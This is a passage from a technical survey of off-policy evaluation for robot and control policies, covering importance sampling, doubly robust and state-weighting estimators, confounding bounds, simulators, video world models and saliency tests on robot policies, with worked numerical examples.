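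Jiang and Li compared the estimators on the hill-climbing task MountainCar. They collected 5,000 runs of 100 steps from a policy that chose at random among three actions, then evaluated mixtures of this policy and a trained one. When the runs were divided well between the regression and the correction, the doubly robust estimator had smaller errors than step-wise importance sampling for every mixture, in both the ordinary and self-normalised forms. On a simulated sailing task, the self-normalised form did equally well for two of the four mixtures.

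Jiang and Li also used the estimates to decide whether to replace the random driver. They subtracted a multiple of the standard error from each candidate's estimate and chose the candidate with the highest result, keeping the random driver if no candidate scored higher. Importance sampling often rejected good candidates that differed greatly from the random driver, while the doubly robust estimator accepted more of them. To check whether the doubly robust estimator was too lenient, they repeated the test with deliberately bad candidates. With 5,000 runs, it was about as safe as importance sampling.

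### Weighting states

Another way to avoid the product of ratios is to weight individual steps. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a ring of states, where the recorded policy usually moves clockwise and the tested policy usually moves anticlockwise. If each does so with probability 0.9, the average squared weight of a ten-step run is more than a billion. Yet both policies visit every state equally often in the long run, so we only have to correct for the action taken at each step, and the average squared weight is 8.1 for a run of any length.

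In general the two policies also visit the states at different rates, and Liu and colleagues correct for this with the same ratio of visits that Spencer and colleagues use. Each logged step gets the weight

w(s) · π(a | s) / π₀(a | s), with w(s) = d_π(s) / d_π₀(s),

where d_π(s) and d_π₀(s) are the shares of time that the two policies spend in state s.

In the imperfect driver's logs, the light and the previous action agree in 86% of steps, but in a long run of policy A they agree in only half. The state weight is therefore 0.50/0.86, or 0.58, where they agree and 0.50/0.14, or 3.6, where they don't. For steps where the driver repeats the previous action, multiplying by the action ratios gives a weight of 0.65 where the two agree and 36 where they don't. All other steps get a weight of zero. The average squared weight is about 18 for a drive of any length, compared with more than 10⁹⁶ for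 100 steps when weighting whole drives.

An engineer would not know d_π, since the tested policy has never driven. Liu and colleagues find w from the log by a balance condition. In the long run, the tested policy must arrive in each state as often as it is there, so for every state s′

E[ w(s) · π(a | s)/π₀(a | s) − w(s′) | next state is s′ ] = 0.

The method searches for a w that satisfies this balance condition, using a second function to find states where the balance fails. The log must cover every state, and the second function must be flexible enough to detect any imbalance. A poor search gives wrong weights with no obvious sign of the error.

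Liu and colleagues' method still needs the recorded policy's action probabilities. DualDICE (Nachum and colleagues, 2019) removes this requirement by estimating the combined weight for state and action directly. *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation* (2019) combines state weights with a regression, so the result is accurate if either part is.

Even a perfect estimate of policy A's score would not show why the policy fails. A policy that used only the light as input but misclassified it in 45% of steps would have the same score over 100 steps.

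### Why demonstrations are poor material

The imperfect driver was useful because he made mistakes at a known rate, and the log recorded their consequences. Robot demonstrations rarely have these properties.

Skilled demonstrators do nearly the same thing each time, so their recordings cover few alternatives. When actions are continuous, the tested policy's actions hardly ever match the recorded ones exactly. *Off-Policy Evaluation via Off-Policy Classification* (Irpan, Rao and colleagues, 2019) notes that importance sampling isn't well defined for a deterministic policy. We could add noise to the tested policy to obtain usable weights, but we would then be evaluating a noisier policy than the one we want to deploy.

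An online shop can log the probabilities with which its software chose what to display, but a human demonstrator can't report the probability of each action, so we have to estimate it from the recordings. This amounts to cloning the demonstrator, with all the problems of cloning, and any error enters the importance weights. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) used true probabilities in simulated tasks and obtained more accurate importance sampling and doubly robust estimates than an earlier benchmark that had used estimated probabilities.

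Many demonstration datasets also contain no rewards, and engineers often discard failed attempts. If every remaining run succeeded, we could label them all as successes. But a regression trained on those labels could predict success for any policy, as it did with the perfect driver at the light.

The motionless arm is an exception. In the demonstrations that began with a pause, holding still led to another moment at rest. For a policy that always holds still at rest, fitted Q evaluation would apply this transition repeatedly and estimate that the arm stays at rest until time runs out, earning no reward. So the method could in principle predict this failure from successful demonstrations alone. Weighting whole runs could not, because no demonstrator stayed at rest for a whole run. The prediction requires a network that treats all the moments of the pause as the same state. If the network instead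 learned that the arm usually moves after a certain time, it might wrongly predict success.

### When the log omits a cause

All these estimators can fail if the log omits something that influenced both the recorded action and the outcome. In the imperfect driver example, deleting the light from the log leaves only the driver's actions and whether each was right. From these, we want to estimate how often a policy that always goes would be right.

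The driver goes in half of the recorded steps, and 90% of those actions are right. Importance sampling gives these steps a weight of 2 and the others a weight of 0, so its estimate is 0.5 × 2 × 0.9, or 90%. The true value is 50%, because the light is green only half the time. The estimate is too high because the driver mostly went when going was right, and the log no longer shows why. With more data, the estimate would settle more tightly around 90%.

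One response is to calculate a range instead of a single number. Kallus and Zhou, and Namkoong and colleagues, developed such bounds (cited in Bareinboim and colleagues). The analyst assumes a limit Γ on how much the hidden variable can change the odds of the recorded action. If Γ = 1, the variable has no effect on the odds, and if Γ = 2, it can at most double or halve them.

In our example, the driver goes and is wrong in 5% of the recorded steps. Each of these steps should have the weight 1/p, where p is the probability of going at the true colour of the light. The overall odds of going are 1, so the odds at a particular colour lie between 1/Γ and Γ, and 1/p lies between 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. For Γ up to 9, the policy that always goes is therefore wrong at a share of steps between

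0.05 · (1 + 1/Γ) and 0.05 · (1 + Γ).

Setting Γ = 2 gives a range of 85% to 92.5% for how often it is right, which excludes the true value of 50%. The driver's odds of going are 9 at green and 1/9 at red, so the correct limit is Γ = 9, which gives a range of 50% to about 94%. We can't determine Γ from the log, but an analyst can calculate how large it would have to be to reverse a decision, then judge whether a hidden influence of that size is plausible.

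Over many steps, these ranges become too wide to be useful. If Γ is only 1.2, the true weight at one step may be 10% larger than the weight we use. Over 100 steps, the product of the weights we use may be too small by a factor of almost 14,000. Namkoong and colleagues found that even a little hidden influence at every decision can badly bias an estimate, so they developed narrower bounds for cases where it affects only one decision. A medical team might be able to argue that only the first treatment depended on something unrecorded, but a robot demonstrator who acts on an unrecorded cue probably does so at every step.

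Kallus and Zhou later derived bounds for endless runs by limiting the possible state weights, much as Liu and colleagues used state weights to avoid the long product. These bounds also require a limit on the hidden influence, and that limit can't be determined from the log.

A learner that can act and observe rewards doesn't need such bounds, though it is then no longer estimating an outcome from the log alone. In the setting of the carer and the injured arms, Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that a learner with rewards from the real environment can still reach an optimal policy while using the demonstrations.

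### Ranking grasping policies from old attempts

Irpan and colleagues avoided several of these obstacles for tasks that end in success or failure. They looked for a score that ranks policies correctly and did not try to estimate the success rate.

Their policies choose actions with a learned function Q, which predicts how likely an action is to lead to success. The robot takes the action with the highest value. Irpan and colleagues call an action catastrophic if even the best possible policy could no longer succeed after it. Let ε be the average probability that the policy takes such an action at a step when success is still possible, and c the largest chance that bad luck alone makes success impossible at a step. They prove that

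success rate ≥ 1 − T(ε + c).

The bound grows with T instead of T² because the robot can fail only once per run.

The log doesn't say which actions were catastrophic. If a run succeeded, every action in it must have left success possible, but a failed run may contain many good actions as well. Irpan and colleagues therefore treat the steps of successful runs as positive examples and all other steps as unlabelled. One of their scores, SoftOPC, is

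SoftOPC = (average Q in successful runs) − (average Q in all runs).

A good Q function should give higher values to actions in successful runs. Scoring a Q function on this basis requires no action probabilities and no model of the environment.

The most demanding test used 15 models for grasping objects with a real robot arm. The models varied in how well they had learned to handle the differences between simulated and real images. The validation log held 4,000 real attempts, of which 40% had succeeded. Irpan and colleagues then measured the models' real success rates in 714 grasp attempts with seven other sets of objects. The success rates ranged from 17% to 91%, and their rank correlation with SoftOPC was 0.94.

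The obvious alternative is temporal-difference error, the usual training loss for such functions. It measures how far Q(s, a) is from the reward plus the highest Q value in the next state. As with prediction error, the ideal correlation with success is −1. In simulated grasping, the correlation was −0.37 with the training objects and −0.51 with new ones, but on the real robot it was +0.48. With 15 models, a correlation of that size in either direction would arise by chance about 7% of the time, so the reversal is uncertain. Still, the error was not a reliable guide, partly because a policy depends only on which action has the highest value. Scaling up all the values can change the error without changing which actions the policy chooses.

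A third score, the sum of advantages, uses the differences between the value of the recorded action and the highest value in the same state. In both simulated tests, it explained 74% of the variation in success between policies, more than SoftOPC did. On the real robot it explained 12%, compared with 91% for SoftOPC, so the simulated results did not show which score would work on the robot.

SoftOPC would not have helped with a log of flawless demonstrations, because when every run succeeds, the two averages are equal and every policy scores zero. It also can't score most cloned policies, which have no Q function. SoftOPC can miss causal misalignment as well. If the successful runs in the validation log took place in brighter light, a Q function that responded to brightness would also score well. Irpan and colleagues' final trials could have exposed this dependence only if brightness and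 success were related differently in those trials than in the log.

### A common benchmark

Most comparisons of off-policy estimators use simulation, where researchers can run every policy to learn its true value. The best-known benchmark is DOPE (deep off-policy evaluation), which Fu and colleagues published in 2021. DOPE takes its logs from two existing collections, D4RL and RL Unplugged, and adds a set of policies to evaluate (*Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation*, 2023). Many of these policies are snapshots from different stages of training (*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2022), so they range from weak to strong.

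DOPE measures average error, ranking and regret@1 because engineers want different things from an estimate. Regret@1 is the difference in true success rate between the best policy and the one with the highest estimate. Suppose three policies have true success rates of 90%, 50% and 10%, and an estimator gives 60%, 55% and 50%. Its average error is 25 percentage points, but its ranking is perfect and its regret@1 is zero. If the estimates had instead been 50%, 55% and 10%, the average error would have been only 15 points, but the second policy would have ranked first, for a regret@1 of 40 points. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) also divides the average error by the range of the true values, so that tasks with different rewards are comparable.

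The D4RL part is difficult mainly because the tested policies may visit states quite different from those in the log. *Hybrid Value Estimation for Off-policy Evaluation and Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) attributes this to the variety of data sources and to the way the tested policies were trained. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) keeps the same approach. It evaluates ten policies of varying ability on each simulated task and compares fitted Q evaluation, importance sampling, doubly robust estimation and state weighting with methods that generate new states from a model.

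These benchmarks test the estimators under distribution shift, but a simulator supplies the rewards. They can't show how accurate an estimate would be for a robot whose log contains only successful demonstrations and no rewards.

### Values from a policy's own runs

*Offline Policy Evaluation for Manipulation Policies via Discounted Liveness Formulation* (Wang, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating how close a robot manipulation policy is to success at each moment of a run. The method uses real outcomes from the tested policy itself, drawn from runs that ended in success or reached a time limit. The evaluation is offline because it needs no further runs, but it isn't off-policy and doesn't avoid the cost or risk of trying the policy out.

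A run that reaches its time limit might have succeeded with a few more seconds. For example, a robot may have dropped a bowl and just picked it up again when time ran out. Methods that treat every such run as a failure underestimate the policy.

"Liveness" is a term from control theory for whether a system ever reaches a given set of states, here the states in which the task is complete. Wang and colleagues set a target l(s) to −1 in these states and 1 in all others, then estimate

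V(s) = (1 − γ) + γ · min(l(s), V(s′)),

where s′ is the next state and γ is slightly below 1. At k steps before success, the value is 1 − 2γᵏ. With γ = 0.993, it is −1 at success, close to 0 about 99 steps earlier, and close to 1 when success is very far away.

The method first computes values from the successful runs, then uses them as new targets for the whole collection. A state in a timed-out run therefore gets a better value if it resembles a state from which the policy once succeeded, and the improvement carries back to the states that led to it. In practice, which states count as similar depends on a neural network that uses features of the camera images and, in the simulated tasks, the robot's joint readings.

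Wang and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In simulation, the vision-language-action model π0 picked up a bowl and put it on a plate, and a diffusion policy fitted a square nut over a peg. In the third task, a person controlled a real robot arm to fold a cloth. The training sets had 200 runs for each simulated task and 150 for the cloth, half of them successful.

They converted each value into an estimated number of steps to success. For successful runs, they counted the frames where this estimate was lower than the number of steps the run, or its final part, took. For timed-out runs, they counted the frames where it was higher than the usual length of the task. The table compares the method with a Monte Carlo baseline, which learns directly from the total reward of each run.

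| Task | Successful runs: liveness | Successful runs: Monte Carlo | Timed-out runs: liveness | Timed-out runs: Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on plate | 98.0% | 70.1% | 92.4% | 99.9% |
| Nut on peg | 72.8% | 56.3% | 89.1% | 93.4% |
| Cloth folding | 64.3% | 20.0% | 92.3% | 99.1% |

The method detected progress in successful runs much more often, but somewhat overrated timed-out runs. Part of the gain came from the liveness formula. Without the second stage, the formula scored 84.0%, 62.8% and 30.4% on successful runs.

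The two measures are informative only together, because predicting success more often raises the first and lowers the second. A function that always predicted success within one step would score close to 100% on successful runs and 0% on the others. The liveness method had the highest average of the two on every task. But neither measure directly tests the central claim about timed-out runs, which would require letting those runs continue to see whether they succeeded. The second measure counts a prediction of success in a timed-out run as an error even if the policy was about to recover.

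In the nut task, successful and unsuccessful runs often looked alike until the nut slipped, so the network had little basis for telling them apart. Two states with similar images may differ in something the camera doesn't show, such as how firmly the gripper holds the nut, and the method may then assign the value of a good grasp to a bad one. Wang and colleagues also deliberately trained it on equal numbers of successful and timed-out runs, so its values do not directly give how often the policy would succeed in ordinary use.

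## Simulators and learned world models as substitutes

Estimating values from a policy's own runs requires running it on a real robot first, unless a simulator can supply the runs. The simulator computes each new observation from the policy's last action, so the test is closed-loop and doesn't need a log that covers the policy's mistakes. In a simulated version of the traffic light, policy A, which copies its previous action, would make the same 45.5 mistakes in 100 steps as on the road.

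The result depends on how the simulator responds to actions and how its world changes. If the simulated light changed in 1% of steps instead of 5%, policy A would make only 28.7 mistakes. Policy B, which misreads the light in 5% of steps, would still make 5. The simulator would still rank the two policies correctly, but it would understate policy A's failure. If it took the previous action from a recording, the failure would not appear at all.

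### Matching a simulator to a real robot

*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) presents SIMPLER, a set of simulated scenes for testing policies trained on real robots. SIMPLER is designed to rank policies correctly rather than reproduce their exact success rates.

They first matched the arm's motion by replaying recorded commands in the simulator and adjusting the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the arm followed the recorded path. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed a drinks can when it replayed the commands of a successful demonstration. They then matched the images by placing the simulated arm and objects over a photograph of the real background and copying real colours and textures onto them.

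The main comparison used six policy checkpoints and three types of task: picking up a can, moving one object near another, and opening or closing drawers. Simulated and real success rates had an average Pearson correlation of 0.924, compared with 0.308 for a ranking by action error on held-out demonstrations. The correlations for the three task types ranged from 0.855 to 0.976. With six policies, a measured correlation of 0.855 is compatible with a true value from about 0.14 to 0.98. One of the six was a checkpoint from the beginning of training, which is easy to rank because it is so weak.

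Pearson correlation can change a lot by chance when policies have similar success rates, so Li and colleagues also introduced the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV). For each policy i, it takes the largest difference in real success rate, |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, between i and any policy j that the simulator misorders relative to i, then averages over all policies. Suppose three policies really succeed in 80%, 78% and 20% of trials. The MMRV is about 0.01 if the simulator swaps the first two and 0.39 if it swaps the last two, although the rank correlation is 0.5 in both cases. SIMPLER's average MMRV was 0.056, compared with 0.375 for action error.

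The simulator also showed that one policy, Octo-Base, depended on a nuisance feature, the arm's appearance. Octo-Base never succeeded when the simulated arm had its original colours, but it succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one of the corrected versions. RT-1-X was less sensitive to the arm's appearance. When Li and colleagues wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's performance again dropped more than RT-1-X's. Since only the arm's appearance changed in the simulator, this is good evidence of causal misalignment. It also means that a policy that would do well on the real robot may score low in simulation because of the rendering.

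SIMPLER mostly covers rigid objects seen by fixed cameras, and someone has to prepare the objects and scenes partly by hand.

### Video models as simulators

A world model is a learned model of how an environment responds to actions. A video world model, trained on recordings, generates the next camera frames from the current ones and the robot's commands. To evaluate a policy, researchers give it the generated frames, feed its commands back to the world model, and repeat. A person or a vision-language model then labels the resulting video as a success or a failure.

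In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind adapted the video generator Veo 2 to a two-armed robot with four cameras. They compared eight versions of a vision-language-action model on five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Using the generated videos, they ranked the versions accurately. Predicted success rates correlated strongly with real ones but were too low.

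They also edited the opening images to add distracting toys, change the background or introduce a new object to pick up, and then rebuilt these scenes in the laboratory. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates had a correlation of 0.86 across the kinds of change, but this number is uncertain because there were only four kinds. The videos suggested a cause for some failures. For example, when the instruction named an unfamiliar pink brush, the policy reached for a familiar banana.

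The known failures of the Veo system mostly involve contact, particularly with small objects. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The episodes lasted eight seconds, and people had to score them. Choromanski and colleagues also used the system to search for unsafe behaviour. They found a policy that touched a person's hand while reaching for a block, and reproduced the behaviour with real props. Reproducing behaviours this way confirms individual hazards but doesn't show how many the simulator missed.

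Quevedo, Liang and Yang found a similar pattern with WorldGym in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (2025). WorldGym preserved the relative ranking of policies and reproduced arm movements well, but realistic interaction with objects remained difficult. Ctrl-World (Guo et al., 2025) adds several camera views and a memory of earlier frames. According to Choromanski and colleagues, both systems evaluated policies on tasks similar to those in the training data.

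*WorldEval* (2025) generates video from the policy network's internal features instead of the robot's commands, and reports a strong correlation with real performance. However, the internal features may reflect the policy's goal, so the video could show a successful grasp when the actual commands would miss the object.

Several studies report correlations above 0.9, but they use different references. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a model called HF-WM against real trials, while *DreamTrue* (2026) and *RoboScape* (2025) used a conventional simulator.

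| Study | Policies | Reference | Source of the actions | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | 6 general-purpose policies, 90 sessions each | Real robots | Supplied sequences | 0.983 (Pearson) |
| *DreamTrue* | 4 policies in 6 settings each | Simulator | Supplied sequences | 0.937 (Spearman) |
| *RoboScape* | Checkpoints of one diffusion policy, one task | Simulator | Policy acting in the world model | 0.953 (Pearson) |

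Supplied action sequences make the evaluator's job easier. A robot often opens its gripper and tries again after a failed grasp, but carries the object away after a successful one. If the commands come from real sessions, as the matched sessions in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* suggest, they contain clues about what happened. The model could then use them to guess the outcome without predicting the contact correctly. A policy that reacts to generated frames gives no such clues.

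In closed-loop evaluation, an error in one generated frame can change the policy's next action. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) ran three policies on 17 tasks inside five world models, and notes that the same policy may produce different action sequences in each model.

The generated success rates can also be too high. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) tested three policies on three tasks and found that both of its world models made the tasks easier than they were in reality, though it had only five real trials per policy and task. In *DreamTrue*, the baseline models often showed the robot completing a task after a failed grasp. Their predicted success rates were off by an average of 12.9 percentage points, compared with 7.1 for *DreamTrue*'s own model.

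A constant bias would not affect the ranking of policies, but a simulator's bias may differ between them. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar checkpoints may misrank a policy that reaches new states or exploits a flaw in the simulator.

### When a world model confuses evidence with effect

A world model trained on logs can have the same defect as a cloned policy. It may predict recorded outcomes well but still be wrong about what a different action would cause. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) shows how this can happen even with unlimited data.

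In their example, an agent walks into a forest and meets either a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability 0.5. Hugging the teddy earns 1, hugging the grizzly costs 0.5, and running away earns 0. Suppose the agent in the log could see which bear it had met, and hugged 90% of the teddies and 10% of the grizzlies. A model then learns to predict the reward from the actions alone. Since 90% of the logged hugs involved a teddy, it learns

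E[reward | hug] = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−0.5) = 0.85.

An agent that hugged every bear would earn only

E[reward | do(hug)] = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

The model's prediction is correct for the logged agent, but the type of bear is a hidden confounder, like the traffic light we deleted from the driver's log. An agent that could earn 0.6 by staying at home should do so, because even the best behaviour in the forest earns only 0.5 on average. If it planned with this model, it would expect 0.85 from the forest and go there.

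Rezende and colleagues call a model partial if it leaves out some observations. They tested one in a simulated 3D maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right. A trained agent usually turns towards the food, so a turn in its log is evidence of food on that side. The partial model overestimated the chance of finding food at the end of a run.

Their solution is to give the model a variable through which all the agent's information must pass before it affects the action. One choice is the action the agent intended before random exploration altered it. In the forest, suppose the agent always intends to hug teddies and run from grizzlies, but exploration reverses 10% of its choices. This produces the same log as before, with the intention z now recorded. The model learns that a hug earns 1 if the agent intended it and −0.5 if the agent intended to run. Each intention occurs half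 the time, so

E[reward | do(hug)] = Σ P(z) · E[reward | hug, z] = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5) = 0.25.

In the maze, the corrected model used the policy's action probabilities and generated food in about half of its runs, which is the correct frequency. The method requires every action to occur under every value of the added variable. A robot that collects its own data can ensure this, but human demonstrators rarely record their intentions or act at random.

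A video model that receives complete images avoids some of this confounding, but the operator may still act on information the cameras don't record. Suppose a human operator can feel whether the gripper has a firm hold, lifts the object only if it does, and otherwise tries again. In the log, the object rises every time the operator lifts. If 60% of first grasps are firm, and firm and loose grasps look the same on camera, a policy that always lifts after its first grasp will succeed 60% of the time, but the video model would show it succeeding every time. This kind of confounding could explain some of the false completions in *DreamTrue*, but so could a shortage of failed grasps in the training data.

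### Changing the action and keeping the outcome

*Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether a model's errors favour the wrong actions. It studies latent world models, which convert each image to a short code and predict the next code instead of the next image. Low prediction error is easy to achieve in these models, because a network that gives every image the same code predicts perfectly. Planning with models trained on prediction error alone worked about as well as acting at random. On a simulated two-jointed arm, for example, such a model reached the goal in 11% of trials, compared with 14% for random actions.

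The main test used two kinds of model with safeguards against this collapse, in four simulated environments:

1. Take a recorded starting state, action and next state, and calculate the model's error in predicting the next state.
2. Keep both states fixed, and change the action slightly in the direction that most quickly reduces the error.
3. If the changed action has a lower error than the recorded one, execute it in the simulator from the same starting state.
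4. Measure how far the result is from the recorded next state.

In each environment, Wang and colleagues checked 10,000 recorded steps for such alternatives. They then executed 1,000 of these lower-error actions for each model and step size. On average, the actions ended some distance from the recorded outcome. A planner with that outcome as its goal would have chosen them over the recorded action, which reaches the goal exactly.

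The last comparison partly holds by construction. Replaying the recorded action gives a distance of zero, so any action with a different result must land further away. Ordinary prediction error can also produce lower-error alternatives, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose an action a moves an object to position a, and the recorded action is 1. Consider two models:

- The first predicts a + 0.1. It responds correctly to changes in the action but has a constant bias.
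- The second predicts 0.9 + 0.05a. It barely responds to the action.

At the recorded action, the squared error is 0.01 for the first model and 0.0025 for the second. The first model predicts that a = 0.9 will reach the goal, but that action misses by 0.1. The second model predicts that a = 2 will reach the goal, but that action misses by 1. The model with the lower prediction error is therefore much worse for choosing actions.

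The size of the change to the action helps distinguish a tiny bias from weak dependence on the action. A change of 0.05 can reduce the error of a model with either problem, but a change of 0.25 can reduce the error only of the model that depends weakly on the action. Wang and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.25. Alternative actions with lower error generally became rarer as the step grew, but they remained common in several settings at 0.25, so a tiny bias is unlikely to explain all of them. A larger bias could, and the test doesn't distinguish that from weak dependence on the action.

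Their training method adds a penalty when the alternatives have a lower average error than the recorded actions. For one of the two models, this raised planning success from 66.0% to 71.4% on the two-jointed arm and from 82.0% to 95.8% on a strict version of a navigation task. But they varied the random seed only for planning, not for training, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

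An experiment with 5% of the data compared these targeted alternatives with changes in random directions. On the arm, success rose from 48.0% to 53.4% with random changes and to 56.8% with targeted ones. On a cube-moving task, it rose from 65.4% to 66.8% with random changes and to 74.0% with targeted ones. The targeted search therefore seems to matter more for some tasks than others.

A model that ignored the action would incur no penalty, because its error would be the same for every alternative action as for the recorded one. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and use the penalty only alongside other training objectives. Passing the test is therefore not enough to show that a model can evaluate policies.

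### Correcting simulated trials with real ones

If engineers can run a few real trials, they don't have to trust the simulator's success rate. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use prediction-powered inference, which measures a simulator's bias on a small set of paired trials. Each pair consists of a real trial and a simulated trial of the same scene. Let Yᵢ be the real result in scene i and fᵢ the simulated result. With n pairs and N further simulated trials, the simplest estimate is

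success rate ≈ (average f over the N extra trials) + (average of Yᵢ − fᵢ over the n pairs).

Correcting a simulator's estimate with paired real trials has the same structure as the doubly robust estimator, with the simulator in place of the regression. Suppose a policy succeeds in 70% of 1,000 extra simulated trials. In 40 paired scenes, it succeeds 26 times in simulation and 22 times in reality. The correction is −4/40, or −10 percentage points, so the estimated real success rate is 60%.

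The benefit of combining simulated and real results depends on how well they agree scene by scene. If they disagree only in four scenes, where the simulator showed a success and the real robot failed, the combined estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The 40 real trials alone would give about 8 points, and matching the combined estimate would take about 100 real trials. But if the simulated and real results were unrelated from scene to scene, the standard error would rise to about 11 points, even with the same totals, and engineers would do better to ignore the simulator. A simulator that ranks policies well can therefore still be of little use for correcting the success rate of any one policy.

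Badithela and colleagues tested a diffusion policy and the vision-language-action model π0. By adding simulated trials, they needed about 20 to 25% fewer real trials to get similarly tight bounds on success. They also describe a case where the gap between simulation and reality was too large for the simulated trials to help. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) applies the same method to scores for fine manipulation, using simulated scenes reconstructed from real ones.

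The resulting confidence intervals are valid even if the simulator is poor, provided the scenes are independent samples from the conditions of interest and the real trials use a random subset of them. The extra simulated scenes need to come from the same distribution as the paired ones and be converted to simulation in the same way. If the extra scenes had less clutter, for example, the simulated average would rise, the correction would not offset the rise, and the estimate would be too high.

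The correction also applies only to the policy tested in the paired trials. A retrained policy may exploit a different flaw in the simulator, so it needs new real trials.

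## Changing an input and watching the action change

A success rate, whether from a simulator or from real trials, doesn't show which inputs a policy depends on. To find out, researchers can change one input of a trained policy, hold the others fixed and see whether the action changes, as in the traffic light example. The test is harder on a real policy because the suspect feature is usually part of an image rather than a separate input.

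### Hiding parts of the image

Zhang and colleagues, who define causal misalignment as sensitivity to irrelevant image regions, measure it in *Embodied Interpretability* by hiding random parts of recorded images:

1. Run the policy on the complete image and note its action, a.
2. Divide the image into a 7 × 7 grid and choose random cells to hide. Replace these cells with a blurred copy of the same image.
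3. Run the policy on the altered image and calculate the squared distance δ between the new action and a.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with N = 100 random masks.
5. Give each location the score

ISS = Σ δₖ / (N · h), summed over the masks k that hid the location,

where h is the chance that a mask hides any given cell.

The Interventional Significance Score (ISS) of a location estimates how much the action changes on average when a mask hides that location, along with whatever else the mask hides. Scoring one frame takes about 5.2 seconds, compared with 0.08 seconds for an ordinary prediction, so the method suits recordings but is too slow to use on a moving robot.

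The second measure, the Nuisance Mass Ratio, is the share of the highest-scoring pixels, for instance the top 10%, that lie in irrelevant, or nuisance, regions. It needs a label for every pixel, which a simulator can supply, to separate these regions from the robot and from the objects and surfaces needed for the task. Zhang and colleagues expect the ratio to be near 0 for a policy that uses only the robot and the relevant objects.

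Such a policy could still have a higher ratio. Each cell covers 2% of the image, so the top 10% is about five cells. Background pixels next to the gripper also get the same high score as the gripper. The ratio therefore depends partly on how much of the image the relevant objects fill. When the robot closed a jar under four kinds of image disturbance, the ratio was 0.02 to 0.15 for its wrist camera and 0.24 to 0.56 for the front camera.

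The ratio's exact definition also matters. In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues define it as the nuisance regions' share of the total score, which can be high even when the policy ignores those regions. Suppose the action depends on only one of 49 cells and changes by δ = 1 when a mask hides that cell. The relevant cell scores 1, and each irrelevant cell scores h, the share of the masks hiding it that also hide the relevant cell. The relevant cell still ranks first, but with h = 0.3 the 48 irrelevant cells together score 14.4 out of 15.4, a ratio of 94%.

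Blurring removes information, but it also creates an image unlike any in the training data, so the policy may react to the blur itself. A plausible replacement, such as a wall of another colour, would avoid this.

### Influence and prediction error

The procedure compares the new action with the policy's own action on the complete image. The appendix instead describes a comparison with the demonstrator's action, y. If hiding a region changes the policy's action from a to b, then

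(b − y)² = (b − a)² + 2(b − a)(a − y) + (a − y)².

The first term is the region's influence. The middle term is negative if hiding the region moves the action towards the demonstrator's. The last term is the policy's ordinary squared error, which remains even if the region has no effect.

Suppose the demonstrator's action y is 1, but a reflection causes the policy to choose a = 0.5. Hiding the reflection changes the policy's action to b = 0.8. If we score each region by the squared difference between b and the policy's original action a, the reflection scores 0.09 and a region with no effect scores 0. If we compare b with y instead, the reflection scores 0.04 and the region with no effect scores 0.25, so the reflection ranks below a region that doesn't affect the action.

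The first version finds the reflection but doesn't show whether its influence is good or bad. A region that kept the policy from an even worse action, 0.2, would also score 0.09.

### From squared change to probability

In theory, the ISS measures how much hiding a region changes the policy's whole distribution of actions, from p to q. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p(a)/q(a)) over actions a drawn from p, and is zero if p and q are the same.

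Suppose both distributions are Gaussian with the same variance σ², and their means are μ and ν. Then

log(p(a)/q(a)) = [(a − ν)² − (a − μ)²] / (2σ²).

When a is drawn from p, the first square averages σ² + (μ − ν)² and the second averages σ². Therefore

KL = (μ − ν)² / (2σ²).

If an action has several uncorrelated components with the same variance, their terms in the KL divergence add up. So if that variance is fixed, the KL divergence is proportional to the squared change in the average action, which is much easier to calculate.

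This shortcut fails when several actions are reasonable. Suppose a robot passes an obstacle on the left (−1) or the right (+1) with equal probability. If hiding a region makes it drive straight at the obstacle (0), its behaviour changes completely but the average action stays at 0. Comparing single random actions instead of averages can produce the opposite error. Even if hiding the region has no effect, half the comparisons will pair a left turn with a right turn, so the average squared change is 2.

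Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and limit their argument to tasks with one dominant course of action. But π0.5, the policy they tested, uses flow matching rather than a Gaussian with fixed variance. It turns random noise into actions, so it can give different actions for the same image. Their algorithm doesn't list the starting noise among its inputs. If the noise differs between runs, part of the score reflects chance. Using the same noise each time would remove that part, but would not make the squared change equivalent to KL.

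### The test on π0.5

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 on 3,600 demonstrations of 18 simulated tasks. They then tested it on those tasks and 23 new ones, running 25 trials per task for each of five random seeds. Across the 205 combinations of task and seed, the nuisance ratio for the top 10% of pixels had a Pearson correlation of −0.77 with success, so the policy generally did worse on tasks where it responded more to nuisance regions.

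This was the strongest of five correlations, for cut-offs from 1% to 20%. The choice of cut-off probably matters little, because the correlation was only slightly weaker at the extremes.

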